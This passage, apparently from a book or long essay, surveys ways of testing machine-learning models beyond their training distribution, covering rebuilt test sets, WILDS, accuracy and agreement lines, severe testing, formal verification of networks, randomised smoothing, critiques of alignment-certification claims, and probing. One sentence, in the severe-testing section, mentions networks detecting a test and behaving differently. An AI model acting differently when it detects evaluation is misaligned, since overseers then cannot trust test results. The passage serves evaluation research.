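The mildest change is to repeat the original data collection. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They followed the original labelling instructions and took new images from the same sources, including photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. This gave them 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, the collection now called ImageNet-V2.

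Every model they tested did worse on the new images:

| Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| An older network on CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet, an early network, on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Recht and colleagues divide the loss into three parts. One is chance, which accounts for at most about one percentage point either way with 10,000 images. Another is adaptivity, meaning that researchers had tuned their models to the original test images. Later models generally lost less than earlier ones, whereas adaptivity should have made them lose more, because they came after more rounds of tuning. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

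The remaining explanation for the drop in accuracy is a difference between the original ImageNet test images and the new ones, despite the effort to match them. Keeping only the easiest candidate images recovered the original scores almost exactly, so small choices about which images to accept had a large effect. For a model that nobody had tuned on the 50,000 original test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about half a percentage point. A certificate with that margin could be valid for the original source of images but wrong by 11 points for a careful copy of it. The original scores predicted the models' ranking on the new images much better than they predicted accuracy, since the order hardly changed.

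### Corrupted images and suspected shortcuts

Testers can also change the inputs artificially. ImageNet-C applies 19 types of corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity to 50,000 ImageNet test images. The resulting 4.75 million images need no new labelling, because adding fog to a picture of a cat doesn't change the correct label. The tester knows exactly what changed and can measure how quickly accuracy falls as the corruption gets worse.

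It is less clear what such a test implies about natural changes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence on both sides. Training on artificially blurred images improved performance on photographs with real blur. But models that withstand corruption can still fail on images from another collection, and one method that made models more robust on a standard image collection consistently made them less robust on satellite images.

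A stress test checks whether a model relies on one suspected shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, most of the blond people in the training images are women and most of the men have black hair. A model trained to recognise blond hair might therefore learn to recognise women instead. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with blond men, for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The CoinRun test that moved the coin had the same design. Such a test can expose a shortcut with very few cases, and the CelebA test has 180. However, the score does not estimate how often the model will fail in use, because the tester chose the cases for their difficulty.

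In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests to demonstrate underspecification. Models that did equally well on held-out tests performed differently on the stress tests, even when they differed only in the random seed used in training. A good stress-test result therefore applies only to the model that was tested. A model retrained with another seed needs its own stress test, even if its held-out score is the same.

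### Whole hospitals and regions held out

Natural changes are harder to arrange, because testers need labelled data from several places. WILDS is a set of ten such collections, each divided into domains such as hospitals, cameras or countries. In most of them, some domains appear only in the test data. Koh and colleagues compare a model's score under the changed conditions with the score it could have had without the change.

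| Task | What is new in the test | Score without the change | Score with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in wildlife photographs | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields | Countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Identifying land use from satellites, worst region | Years | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing names in computer code | Repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

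The scores are accuracies in per cent, except those for the wildlife photographs, where the researchers used an average that gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

The score a model would get without the change is not always easy to define. In the wheat collection, the training images come from Europe and the test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart, so a model might do worse on the test images even if it had trained on similar ones. Koh and colleagues therefore trained another model on a mixture of images from both regions and tested it on the same kind of images as the original model. Its score of 63.3 suggests that the change of region, rather than the difficulty of the fields, caused most of the loss.

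The same check gave a different result for records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a suspect had a weapon. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations. But training specifically on the groups or locations with the worst results did not help, so distribution shift could not explain the differences.

Standard models lost accuracy in all ten WILDS collections, but Koh and colleagues selected the collections for that reason, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often a change of place does harm. They left out others where the loss was small, including some with reviews from later years or of other types of product.

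Testing one change at a time can also miss problems. On the satellite images, accuracy differed between regions only when the images also came from later years. A developer who had tested new regions and new years separately would not have found the difference.

Three training methods designed for changed conditions rarely did better than ordinary training. One exception was a task in which the model had to identify abuse in online comments. A method that gives most weight to the group with the most errors raised accuracy for the worst-served demographic group from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the ordinary model's average of 92.2%.

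### Choosing a model without deployment data

A developer usually trains many versions of a model and has to pick one before seeing any labelled cases from deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that this choice needs an assumption just as training does. They compare three methods:

- Keep back some cases from every training domain, and choose the model that does best on them. This assumes that deployment will be similar to training.
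- Leave out each training domain in turn, train on the others, and choose the settings with the best average score on the domain left out. This assumes that the training domains and the deployment domain are draws from one "meta-distribution", a probability distribution over domains.
- Choose the model that does best on labelled cases from the test domain. The researchers include this for comparison only, since a developer would not have those cases.

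"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports results from 45,900 networks trained in DomainBed, a test system with seven image collections and nine training methods. Carefully implemented ordinary training did at least as well as the specialised methods. On PACS, a collection of art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, its accuracy on the style left out of training averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result.

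According to Koh and colleagues, DomainBed also showed that models did better on a new domain when they were chosen using held-out cases from the training domains than when they were chosen using a whole held-out domain. This is surprising, because leaving out a domain imitates the real task more closely. But many DomainBed collections have only about four domains, which can be as different as cartoons and photographs. Reserving one for the final test and another for choosing the model leaves only two for training. Koh and colleagues found that choosing with separate domains worked as well or better in WILDS, where most collections have many more domains.

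Accuracy on cases from the training domains can be a poor basis for choosing a network to use in a new domain. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that networks with high accuracy on such cases often did badly in the new domain, and attributes much of this to misleading correlations that the cases share with the training data.

### What is new to a language model?

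An out-of-distribution (OOD) test requires a description of the training distribution. Koh and colleagues could give one because they decided which hospitals and repositories to train on. Large language models train on a substantial part of the public web, and their developers often do not publish what they used. The held-out code in WILDS comes from GitHub, so a language model trained on public code may have trained on the test files too.

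Suppose that a model answers 80% of a published test correctly. If the model memorised the answers to a share c of the questions, and gets all of those right, its accuracy on the remaining questions is

(0.8 − c) / (1 − c).

This is 80% if c is zero, 60% if c is a half, and zero if c is 80%. The score is the same in all three cases, and a tester without access to the training data cannot easily tell which value of c is correct.

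Testers can write new questions after the developer has collected the training data, and keep them private. This rules out memorised answers, but a new question can still closely resemble thousands of old ones. The rebuilt ImageNet test was similar, with new photographs of familiar things. To test a larger change, the tester has to argue that the questions differ in kind, and that argument also depends on what was in the training data.

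Testers can also alter a published question so that its old answer becomes wrong, for example by changing the numbers in a word problem. If the model does much worse on the altered questions, and they are no harder, it was probably relying on details of the originals. Testers can conclude this without seeing the training data. A good score on both versions is harder to interpret, because the model may have trained on many variations.

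Developers can also leave a whole type of task out of the last stage of training, but the model may have been trained on it earlier. A similar problem arises with images. Yu and colleagues include networks that start from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, and leave one visual style out of the later training. If that style is sketches, CLIP had almost certainly been trained on some already.

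Nobody can guarantee that an English sentence combines words in a way that is new to a model trained on the web. Researchers avoid this problem in small experiments by controlling all the training data. Koh and colleagues mention SCAN and COGS, two artificial language tests in which familiar words appear in new combinations. A tester could also invent a language with its own words and grammar, but success in that language might be weak evidence of how well the model would do the tasks people want it to do.

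A certificate for a language model is therefore clearer if it describes the test directly, stating when the questions were written, who had access to them and how they differ from published ones. "Tested out of distribution" has no definite meaning if nobody outside the company can say what the distribution was.

### Predicting accuracy from a line

Recht and colleagues found that a model's old score predicted its new score very well. John Miller and colleagues later found a similar pattern, which they called accuracy-on-the-line, for many other changes. When each model's accuracy on the new source is plotted against its accuracy on the original source, the points lie close to a straight line. The fit is better after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

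A developer who knows the line can predict a new model's accuracy from its old score. But drawing the line requires labelled cases from the new source. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way round this for neural networks, using how often pairs of networks give the same answer. The simpler version of their method works as follows:

1. Take a set of networks and measure each one's accuracy on labelled cases from the original source.
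2. For every pair of networks, measure how often they agree on those cases and how often they agree on unlabelled inputs from the new source.
3. Apply the probit transformation to all of these rates.
4. Plot agreement on the new source against agreement on the original one, and fit a straight line. If the points do not lie close to it, do not rely on the method.
5. Assume that the line for accuracy has the same slope and height. Put each network's original accuracy into the equation of the line, and convert the result back to a percentage.

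For the change from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. An original accuracy of 80% is 0.842 on the probit scale, which the line converts to 0.544, or an accuracy of 70.7%. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted using labels gives 68.7%, so the estimate without labels is two percentage points too high.

A more elaborate version also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new inputs. Its estimates were off by an average of 2.1 percentage points on ImageNet-V2 and 1.3 on the satellite images from WILDS. Copies saved at different stages of one training run also gave good estimates, so the method does not require a large collection of separately trained networks.

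Nobody has a full explanation for why accuracy and agreement follow the same line, and for simpler models, such as logistic regression, they do not. There is a partial explanation for the accuracy line, which Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, restate from Miller and colleagues. Suppose that there are two classes, that each has a bell-shaped distribution of inputs, and that the two are mirror images centred on μ and −μ. Let Σ describe their spread. A linear classifier with coefficients θ that separates the classes at zero has an accuracy of

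Φ(θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)),

where Φ reverses the probit transformation. Suppose that the change multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ. Every classifier's accuracy on the probit scale is then multiplied by α/γ, so all the points lie on a line with that slope. If α/γ is 0.75, for example, an accuracy of 95% falls to about 89%. The result no longer holds exactly if the centres move in a different direction or the spread changes shape.

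### When the line breaks

For the tissue images from different hospitals, there is almost no linear relation between accuracy before and after the change. Kim and colleagues report that on these images, and on CIFAR-10 images with a type of random noise, networks with original accuracies of about 92% to 95% could score anywhere from 10% to 50% after the change. Baek and colleagues also cite work in which models that were more accurate on the original source tended to be less accurate on the new one.

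The agreement method gives some warning when accuracy does not follow a line. In the experiments by Baek and colleagues, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line for the tissue images or the wildlife cameras, and the method's average error was about five percentage points on both. Garg and colleagues' confidence-threshold method had an average error of about 12 points on each and gives no such warning.

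Kim and colleagues often restored the line by adapting the networks to unlabelled inputs from the new source. On the noisy CIFAR-10 images, this cut the average error of the accuracy estimates from 12.0 to 2.3 points. After adaptation, the change in the networks' internal representations was close to the simple change of scale in the theorem. However, the adapted network keeps adapting as inputs arrive, so a certificate would have to cover the adaptation procedure as well as the network the developer originally tested.

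A straight line of agreement also does not prove that the accuracy estimate is right. Suppose ten networks have all learned to label cats as dogs and dogs as cats when the corner pixel is not red. If every new image has a yellow corner, the networks will agree with each other as often as before, so the method will predict that accuracy has not changed, even though nearly every answer is wrong. The method assumes that the networks do not all make the same new mistakes.

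Lee, Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation*, compare a model with a copy adapted to the new inputs. They start from the fact that the model's error is at most its rate of disagreement with the copy plus the copy's error. A developer can measure the disagreement without labels, but not the copy's error, which has the same role as λ in the earlier bounds.

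### Ten methods on 29 changes

Yu and colleagues compared ten methods of this kind on 29 collections, using 1,444 trained networks. For each collection, they ranked the networks by each method's prediction and by the networks' actual accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

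| Collection | What changed | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.991 | 0.951 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.932 | 0.970 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Repeated collection | 0.996 | 0.993 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Cameras | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | −0.637 | 0.296 | 2 |
| CelebA | Mix of sex and hair colour | 0.162 | 0.392 | 0 |
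| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Patient group | −0.530 | 0.052 | 1 |

The agreement method was effective on 20 of the 29 collections and the confidence threshold on 19. Both did very well on artificial corruption, which researchers had used most often to evaluate such methods. On tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17), a developer who picked the network with the highest predicted accuracy would tend to pick a bad one.

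The methods did worst on groups for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In CelebA, networks often label blond men as not blond with high confidence, so a method that relies on confidence counts these mistakes as correct answers. To check whether the methods fail on small groups in general, Yu and colleagues predicted accuracy for single object categories in PACS. Five of the methods had an average correlation between 0.64 and 0.79 in every category. This suggests that the methods fail because of the shortcut, not because the group is only part of the data.

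Even a perfect correlation between estimated and actual accuracy would not be enough to certify how accurate a network is. A method that overestimates every network's accuracy by 20 percentage points would still rank the networks correctly. Ranking is enough for choosing a network, but a hospital also needs to know whether the best one is accurate enough to use.

### Domains as a sample

The results of an out-of-distribution test are also observed outcomes. Good results at a new hospital show that a model works there, but relying on it at the next hospital assumes that the next change will resemble those already tested. One way to make this assumption precise is to treat the tested domains as random draws from a meta-distribution, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do for leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. The number of domains tested then matters more than the number of images.

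The tissue collection shows how large the difference can be. If its 85,054 test images were independent, Hoeffding's margin for the model's error at the test hospital would be about 0.4 percentage points, but all of the images come from that one hospital.

Suppose a developer sets a minimum accuracy and the model reaches it in each of n randomly chosen domains. If the model would fall short in a share p of all domains, the probability of n successes is (1 − p)^n. As with the 3/n rule, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this probability is below 5%.

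| Domains tested, all successful | Largest share of failing domains still possible, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A model that succeeds at one hospital could therefore still fail at 95% of hospitals. The success is useful, because the model could have failed, but it gives almost no statistical evidence about hospitals in general.

Average scores have the same problem. With ordinary training on PACS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got accuracies of 88.1% on art, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches. If these were four independent draws from a bell curve, the usual 95% interval would run from about 71% to 100% for the average over all styles, and from about 53% to 100% for one new style. This calculation is generous, because the training sets overlap and the styles were not chosen at random.

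The domains available for testing are rarely a random sample. Hospitals that share data with researchers may be larger or better equipped than others, and they may use similar scanners. Testing more of them would make an estimate for that type of hospital more precise, but would provide little information about a rural clinic. The tests also cover only past conditions. If a new disease changes conditions everywhere at once, the meta-distribution itself shifts, and the developer again has to generalise from one distribution to another, this time over hospitals rather than patients.

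More domains are still useful. The more than 200 cameras in the wildlife training set cover a wide range of lighting, vegetation and angles. A developer who tested on hundreds of others would have good reason to expect similar results from the next camera, provided its site is like the old ones, which an ecologist can often judge.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that a claim is supported when it passes a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Passing counts for little if the claim would have passed even if it were false. By this standard, test images with red corners give no support to the claim that a network ignores the corner, however many there are. Changing the corner to yellow in a hundred of the images would test that claim much more severely.

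For claims about a population of domains, Mayo's severity requirement calls for as large a sample as the earlier calculation did. Suppose the claim is that a model would fail at fewer than 10% of hospitals. If the claim is false, a test at one randomly chosen hospital has as little as a 10% chance of revealing a failure. Tests at 29 randomly chosen hospitals have at least a 95% chance of revealing one.

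Choosing tests deliberately can make them more informative. Koh and colleagues built WILDS from datasets on which standard models lost accuracy, so a model that does well on it has passed tests that standard models fail. To check that a model doesn't infer hair colour from gender, 180 photographs of blond men can be better evidence than thousands of ordinary portraits.

A tester can also measure a test's severity by planting the fault. For example, they could train several networks to reverse their answers when the corner is not red, and check how many of them the test catches. If it misses half, passing it is weak evidence that another network lacks the fault. This check works only if the planted fault resembles one that ordinary training might produce, and if the networks do not detect the test and behave differently as a result.

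Severe testing is most convincing for claims about the model itself. A network whose internal values are fixed will give the same output for the same input next year, apart from any deliberate randomness. If the corner pixel has no effect on its output today, it will have none next year, whatever else changes. Claims about accuracy at future hospitals also depend on the patients, the scanners and the doctors' definitions of disease, which can all change after the test.

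Mayo's approach answers part of Goodman's puzzle. When several rules fit the data, a tester can treat a rule that has passed tests capable of revealing its faults as better supported than one that has not faced such tests. But a test is severe only with respect to the faults it could reveal. An engineer who changes the corner pixel learns nothing about how the system responds to the pixel next to it, and has to think of testing that pixel too, or of a test that covers both.

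## Proving properties of a model and inspecting its workings

For some networks, a developer can use the trained parameters to prove how the network will behave across a whole range of inputs, including changes to many pixels at once, without testing each input.

### A property as a formula

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. For a network, the property usually has the form "for every input in this region, the output meets this condition". For a photograph of a cat, the region could be all the images that can be made by changing the colour of one corner pixel, and the condition could be that "cat" scores higher than "dog". A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this region contains about 16.8 million images, and a computer could run the network on all of them. If two pixels could vary, there would be about 280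 trillion images, and a proof would be much more practical than testing each one.

Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). Once the state of every ReLU is known, the network is a linear formula. An exact solver looks for an input that violates the property. It splits the problem into cases, with a particular ReLU on in one and off in the other, and rules out cases that contain no such input. If it rules out every case, the property holds. If the solver finds a violating input, anyone can check it by running the network.

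Bound propagation is faster but can be inconclusive. It works out the range of each unit from the ranges of the units before it. For example, suppose a tiny network computes

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), for x between 0 and 2,

and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The first unit ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so bound propagation gives an upper limit of 2 − 0 = 2, which is too high. The limit is loose because the first unit is never 2 when the second is 0. An exact solver considers two cases. If x is at most 1, the second unit is off and y = x. If x is greater than 1, both units are on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. So y never exceeds 1. Alternatively, we can cut the range of x into four equal pieces and propagate bounds through each. The highest limit is then 1.5, which is enough. The best current tools combine splitting and bound propagation in this way.

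### The collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied an exact solver to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had used a lookup table of over 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, and its developers found that 45 small networks could replace the table in less than 3 MB. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a wrong recommendation between the simulated cases.

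Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and recommends the one with the lowest score. One property is that the network does not recommend "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. The solver proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours altogether.

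| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" does not win | 42 | Proved for all |
| Distant, much slower aircraft: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Distant, much slower aircraft: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
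| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The counterexample in the last row showed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the third row came from the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous recommendation, which people later judged acceptable. The formula in that row did not express what they wanted, so a proof of it would have certified the wrong property.

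The solver also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds its results, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the rounding error do not guarantee that the proofs are sound.

### What current tools can prove

Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The time limit was 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, some of which had originally taken days.

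The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million adjustable values, but some of the properties checked for it allowed only a single pixel to vary. Another set of problems covered camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are harder to verify. The two image-classifying transformers in one set had at most 76,000 adjustable values and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The safety filters that Lamb and colleagues certified statistically had up to 8 billion adjustable values.

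Image classifiers usually need special training before these tools can prove much about them, and this training lowers their accuracy. Some of the competition's problems came from the networks below. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no small change to the pixels alters the label.

| Images | Largest change to each pixel value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
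|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

An ordinary ResNet-18 gets over 95% on CIFAR-10, so even the smallest of these guarantees comes at a high price.

The tools can also be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, but 94 from the tool that came fourth and 955 from a tool with a late bug. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers discover a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Two sets of problems help expose such errors, one with answers known in advance and another with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the long run, Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce proofs that others can check.

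### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can provide guarantees for networks that are too large for these tools. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved the standard bound in 2019. The method works as follows:

1. Make many copies of an image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on all the copies and output the most common label.
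3. From the votes, calculate a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
4. If p is above one half, the result of the vote stays the same for every image within a distance R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p) of the original. Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Changing the image moves the cloud of noisy copies. The winning label loses the most votes when a flat boundary, at right angles to the movement, separates the copies given that label from the rest. In this worst case, moving the image by a distance r reduces the label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half while r is less than R.

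The corner pixel example shows what this method can detect. Changing the pixel from red to yellow raises its green value from 0 to 1 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the distance is 1. Suppose σ is 0.5. If a network ignores the corner and labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat", R is about 1.16, and the guarantee covers the yellow corner. If a network instead reverses its answer whenever the corner's green value is above 0.5, the noise pushes the value past that point in 16% of the copies, so the network labels at most 84% of them "cat". R is then only about 0.5, and the guarantee does not cover the yellow corner.

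This method doesn't require access to the network's parameters, since the tester only has to run the network on chosen inputs. However, the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network, and there is a small chance that the sampled votes are misleading. The noise also makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes of up to 0.5.

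### Stable but wrong

Katz and colleagues call a network locally robust at an input if it gives the same label to every input within a certain distance. The definition does not require the label to be right. A network that outputs "dog" for every image is robust at every input, and proving robustness around a misclassified image of a cat only shows that the network misclassifies similar images too. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only images that the network labels correctly, but someone has to supply the correct labels, as in any held-out test.

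Stability can also be undesirable. As another aircraft approaches, a collision-avoidance system has to switch at some point from "clear of conflict" to a turn. A network that gave the same recommendation on both sides of that point would be wrong on one of them.

The choice of region also limits what a proof shows. One set of problems in the competition concerns a small network that recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for a sentence and its automatically generated rephrasings. The property to be proved is that every point in the box gets the right label. A proof covers infinitely many points, but a real user's rephrasing may fall outside the box.

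Proof and testing can achieve more together than either can alone. Suppose a solver proves, for each of 10,000 independent test images, that changing the colour of the corner pixel never changes the network's answer. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident that the corner affects the answer for at most 0.03% of images from that source. The corner's colour also doesn't affect the correct label. The network's error rate with yellow corners is therefore at most 0.03 percentage points higher than with red ones, if nothing else about the images changes. This certifies behaviour under a shift before anyone has seen an image from the new source, but it requires somebody to think of checking the corner.

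### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that nobody can do this for alignment in general. An aligned system here is one that meets a mathematically specified standard of behaviour over all possible inputs. Agarwal considers three requirements for a procedure that receives a system and outputs "aligned" or "unaligned":

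- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

According to the paper, a procedure can meet any two of these requirements but not all three.

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a given property is NP-complete, so no fast method can work for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can carry out any computation with unlimited memory, no method works in every case, however long it runs. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not such systems, because their memory and precision are limited.

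The other theorem concerns evidence. A tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one may behave identically on all of them. The procedure must then give both the same verdict. A sound procedure cannot accept the misaligned system, so it must also reject the aligned one. This resembles Arvan's argument about rules that fit the same observations.

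Agarwal illustrates both theorems with systems that take a number x between 0 and 1 and output 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no such input cannot tell them apart.

The example undermines the second theorem. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, which here is just the number θ. The verifier can compare θ with 0.05, which is sound, complete and takes one step. The proof assumes that the verifier only tries inputs, but the definition doesn't require this. Even a tester who cannot read θ could try x = 0.05, which gives 1 for the threshold of 0.04 and 0 for 0.06. This test would reject only one aligned system, the one with a threshold of exactly 0.05. Agarwal also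 proves that a verifier limited to n inputs can miss a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. But in that proof Agarwal sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its inputs, whereas a real verifier would normally know the boundary first.

The same problem affects the claim that the two barriers are independent. Agarwal argues that the limit on evidence would remain even if P = NP. But there would then be a fast exact solver for ReLU networks and the kinds of formula that exact solvers handle. It would work from the parameters rather than a sample of inputs, so it could be sound, complete and tractable.

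Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. Bound propagation certified this property on only 49% of the square, which Agarwal presents as the gap that the second theorem predicts. However, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so checking the corners of every piece would show whether the property holds throughout the square. The property may also have been false, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of points.

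The theorem about computation is sound but concerns only the worst case. An NP-complete problem can still have many easy instances, as the ACAS Xu proofs show. A developer also needs to train only one good system that the tool can certify, even if the tool cannot recognise every aligned system. The special training for image classifiers has this aim.

The theorem about evidence holds for a regulator who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. For a developer with full access, the lack of a formula for the desired behaviour is probably a bigger obstacle than either theorem. People have written usable formulas for collision avoidance, but nobody has written one for a chatbot that behaves well in every conversation. Agarwal recommends that any safety claim state which requirement it relaxes and which inputs it covers, and this is good advice even if the second theorem fails.

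### Identical predictions, different workings

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a narrower result about what can be learned from a model's parameters. They show that two models can differ greatly after a shift in conditions even if they match on every certificate that depends only on inputs, correct answers and the model's predictions under the original test conditions. Such certificates include accuracy, calibration and the coverage of conformal prediction.

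The proof uses a feature v that is always zero in the test data. One model gives v a weight of zero, and the other gives it a large weight W. Since W × 0 = 0, they make identical predictions on every test case. If v becomes 1 in some cases once the models are in use, the second model's scores change by W in those cases, which can reverse its answers. In an experiment, two such models made identical predictions under the original conditions. After the researchers activated the feature, one had an accuracy of 0.82 and the other 0.41.

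This is an extreme form of underspecification, and the feature v has the same role as the red pixel. Someone who could read the weights would notice the difference immediately. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting such a fault before deployment requires access to the model's structure, but that follows only if the tester is limited to inputs like those in the original test. A tester who can submit a case with v set to 1 will see the predictions differ without reading the weights. Access to the parameters is still valuable because a tester who would never have thought of changing v can see from them that it matters.

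The weights also do not show which model is right. If v were a symptom that appeared only with a new disease, the model that used it might be better. To decide between them, a developer has to know whether the answer should depend on v.

### Present but unused

It is much harder to see what information a large network uses. A common method is to train a probe, a simple formula that estimates some quantity from the network's internal values. If the estimates are accurate, the network contains information about that quantity, but *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) shows that the network may not use it.

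Researchers trained a network to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum. A probe could calculate the pendulum's energy almost perfectly from the network's internal values. The researchers then replaced the part of those values that the probe relied on with the corresponding part from a pendulum with a different energy, and let the network finish its prediction. If the network had used this part to make its prediction, the output should have changed with the substituted energy. The correlation between the change in energy and the change in output was −0.01, so the probe's success was not evidence that the network used this part of its internal values.

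A further experiment tested 12 models on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe could recover the relevant quantity perfectly from all 12, but only six generalised outside the training distribution, with an accuracy of 1.00. The other six had an accuracy of 0.14. A measure based on the substitution method averaged about 0.66 for the models that generalised and −0.13 for those that failed. Its correlation with accuracy across the 12 models was 0.97.

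This is good evidence that inspection can reveal a difference that a probe misses, but the correlation is less impressive than it sounds. If the models fall into two distinct groups, any measure that separates the groups will have a high correlation, so the figure is weak evidence about intermediate cases. Liao and Cao also interpret their measure inconsistently. In their advice for practice, they take a large value as a sign that a model stores a quantity without using it, but in this experiment the models with large values were the ones that used it. They acknowledge that they have shown the link with accuracy only on a controlled task. They also knew which quantity the models ought to use, which a developer may not know for a less understood task.

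### Guaranteed safe AI

Most people want guarantees about what a system does to the world, not only about its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

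The main objection is that the proof is only as reliable as the world model. The verification competition already includes small examples of this problem. In one, the task is to prove that a network controls a drone stably. Another small network, trained to approximate the real physics, simulates the drone's motion, so the proof shows only that the controller stabilises the approximation. In another example, a network generates distorted images of handwritten digits, and a proof covers only the distortions it can produce.

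Suppose a proof shows that the probability of a disaster is at most one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. Without knowing what would happen in that case, we can only conclude that the probability of a disaster is at most about 1%. Proving a limit of one in a billion instead would barely lower that figure.

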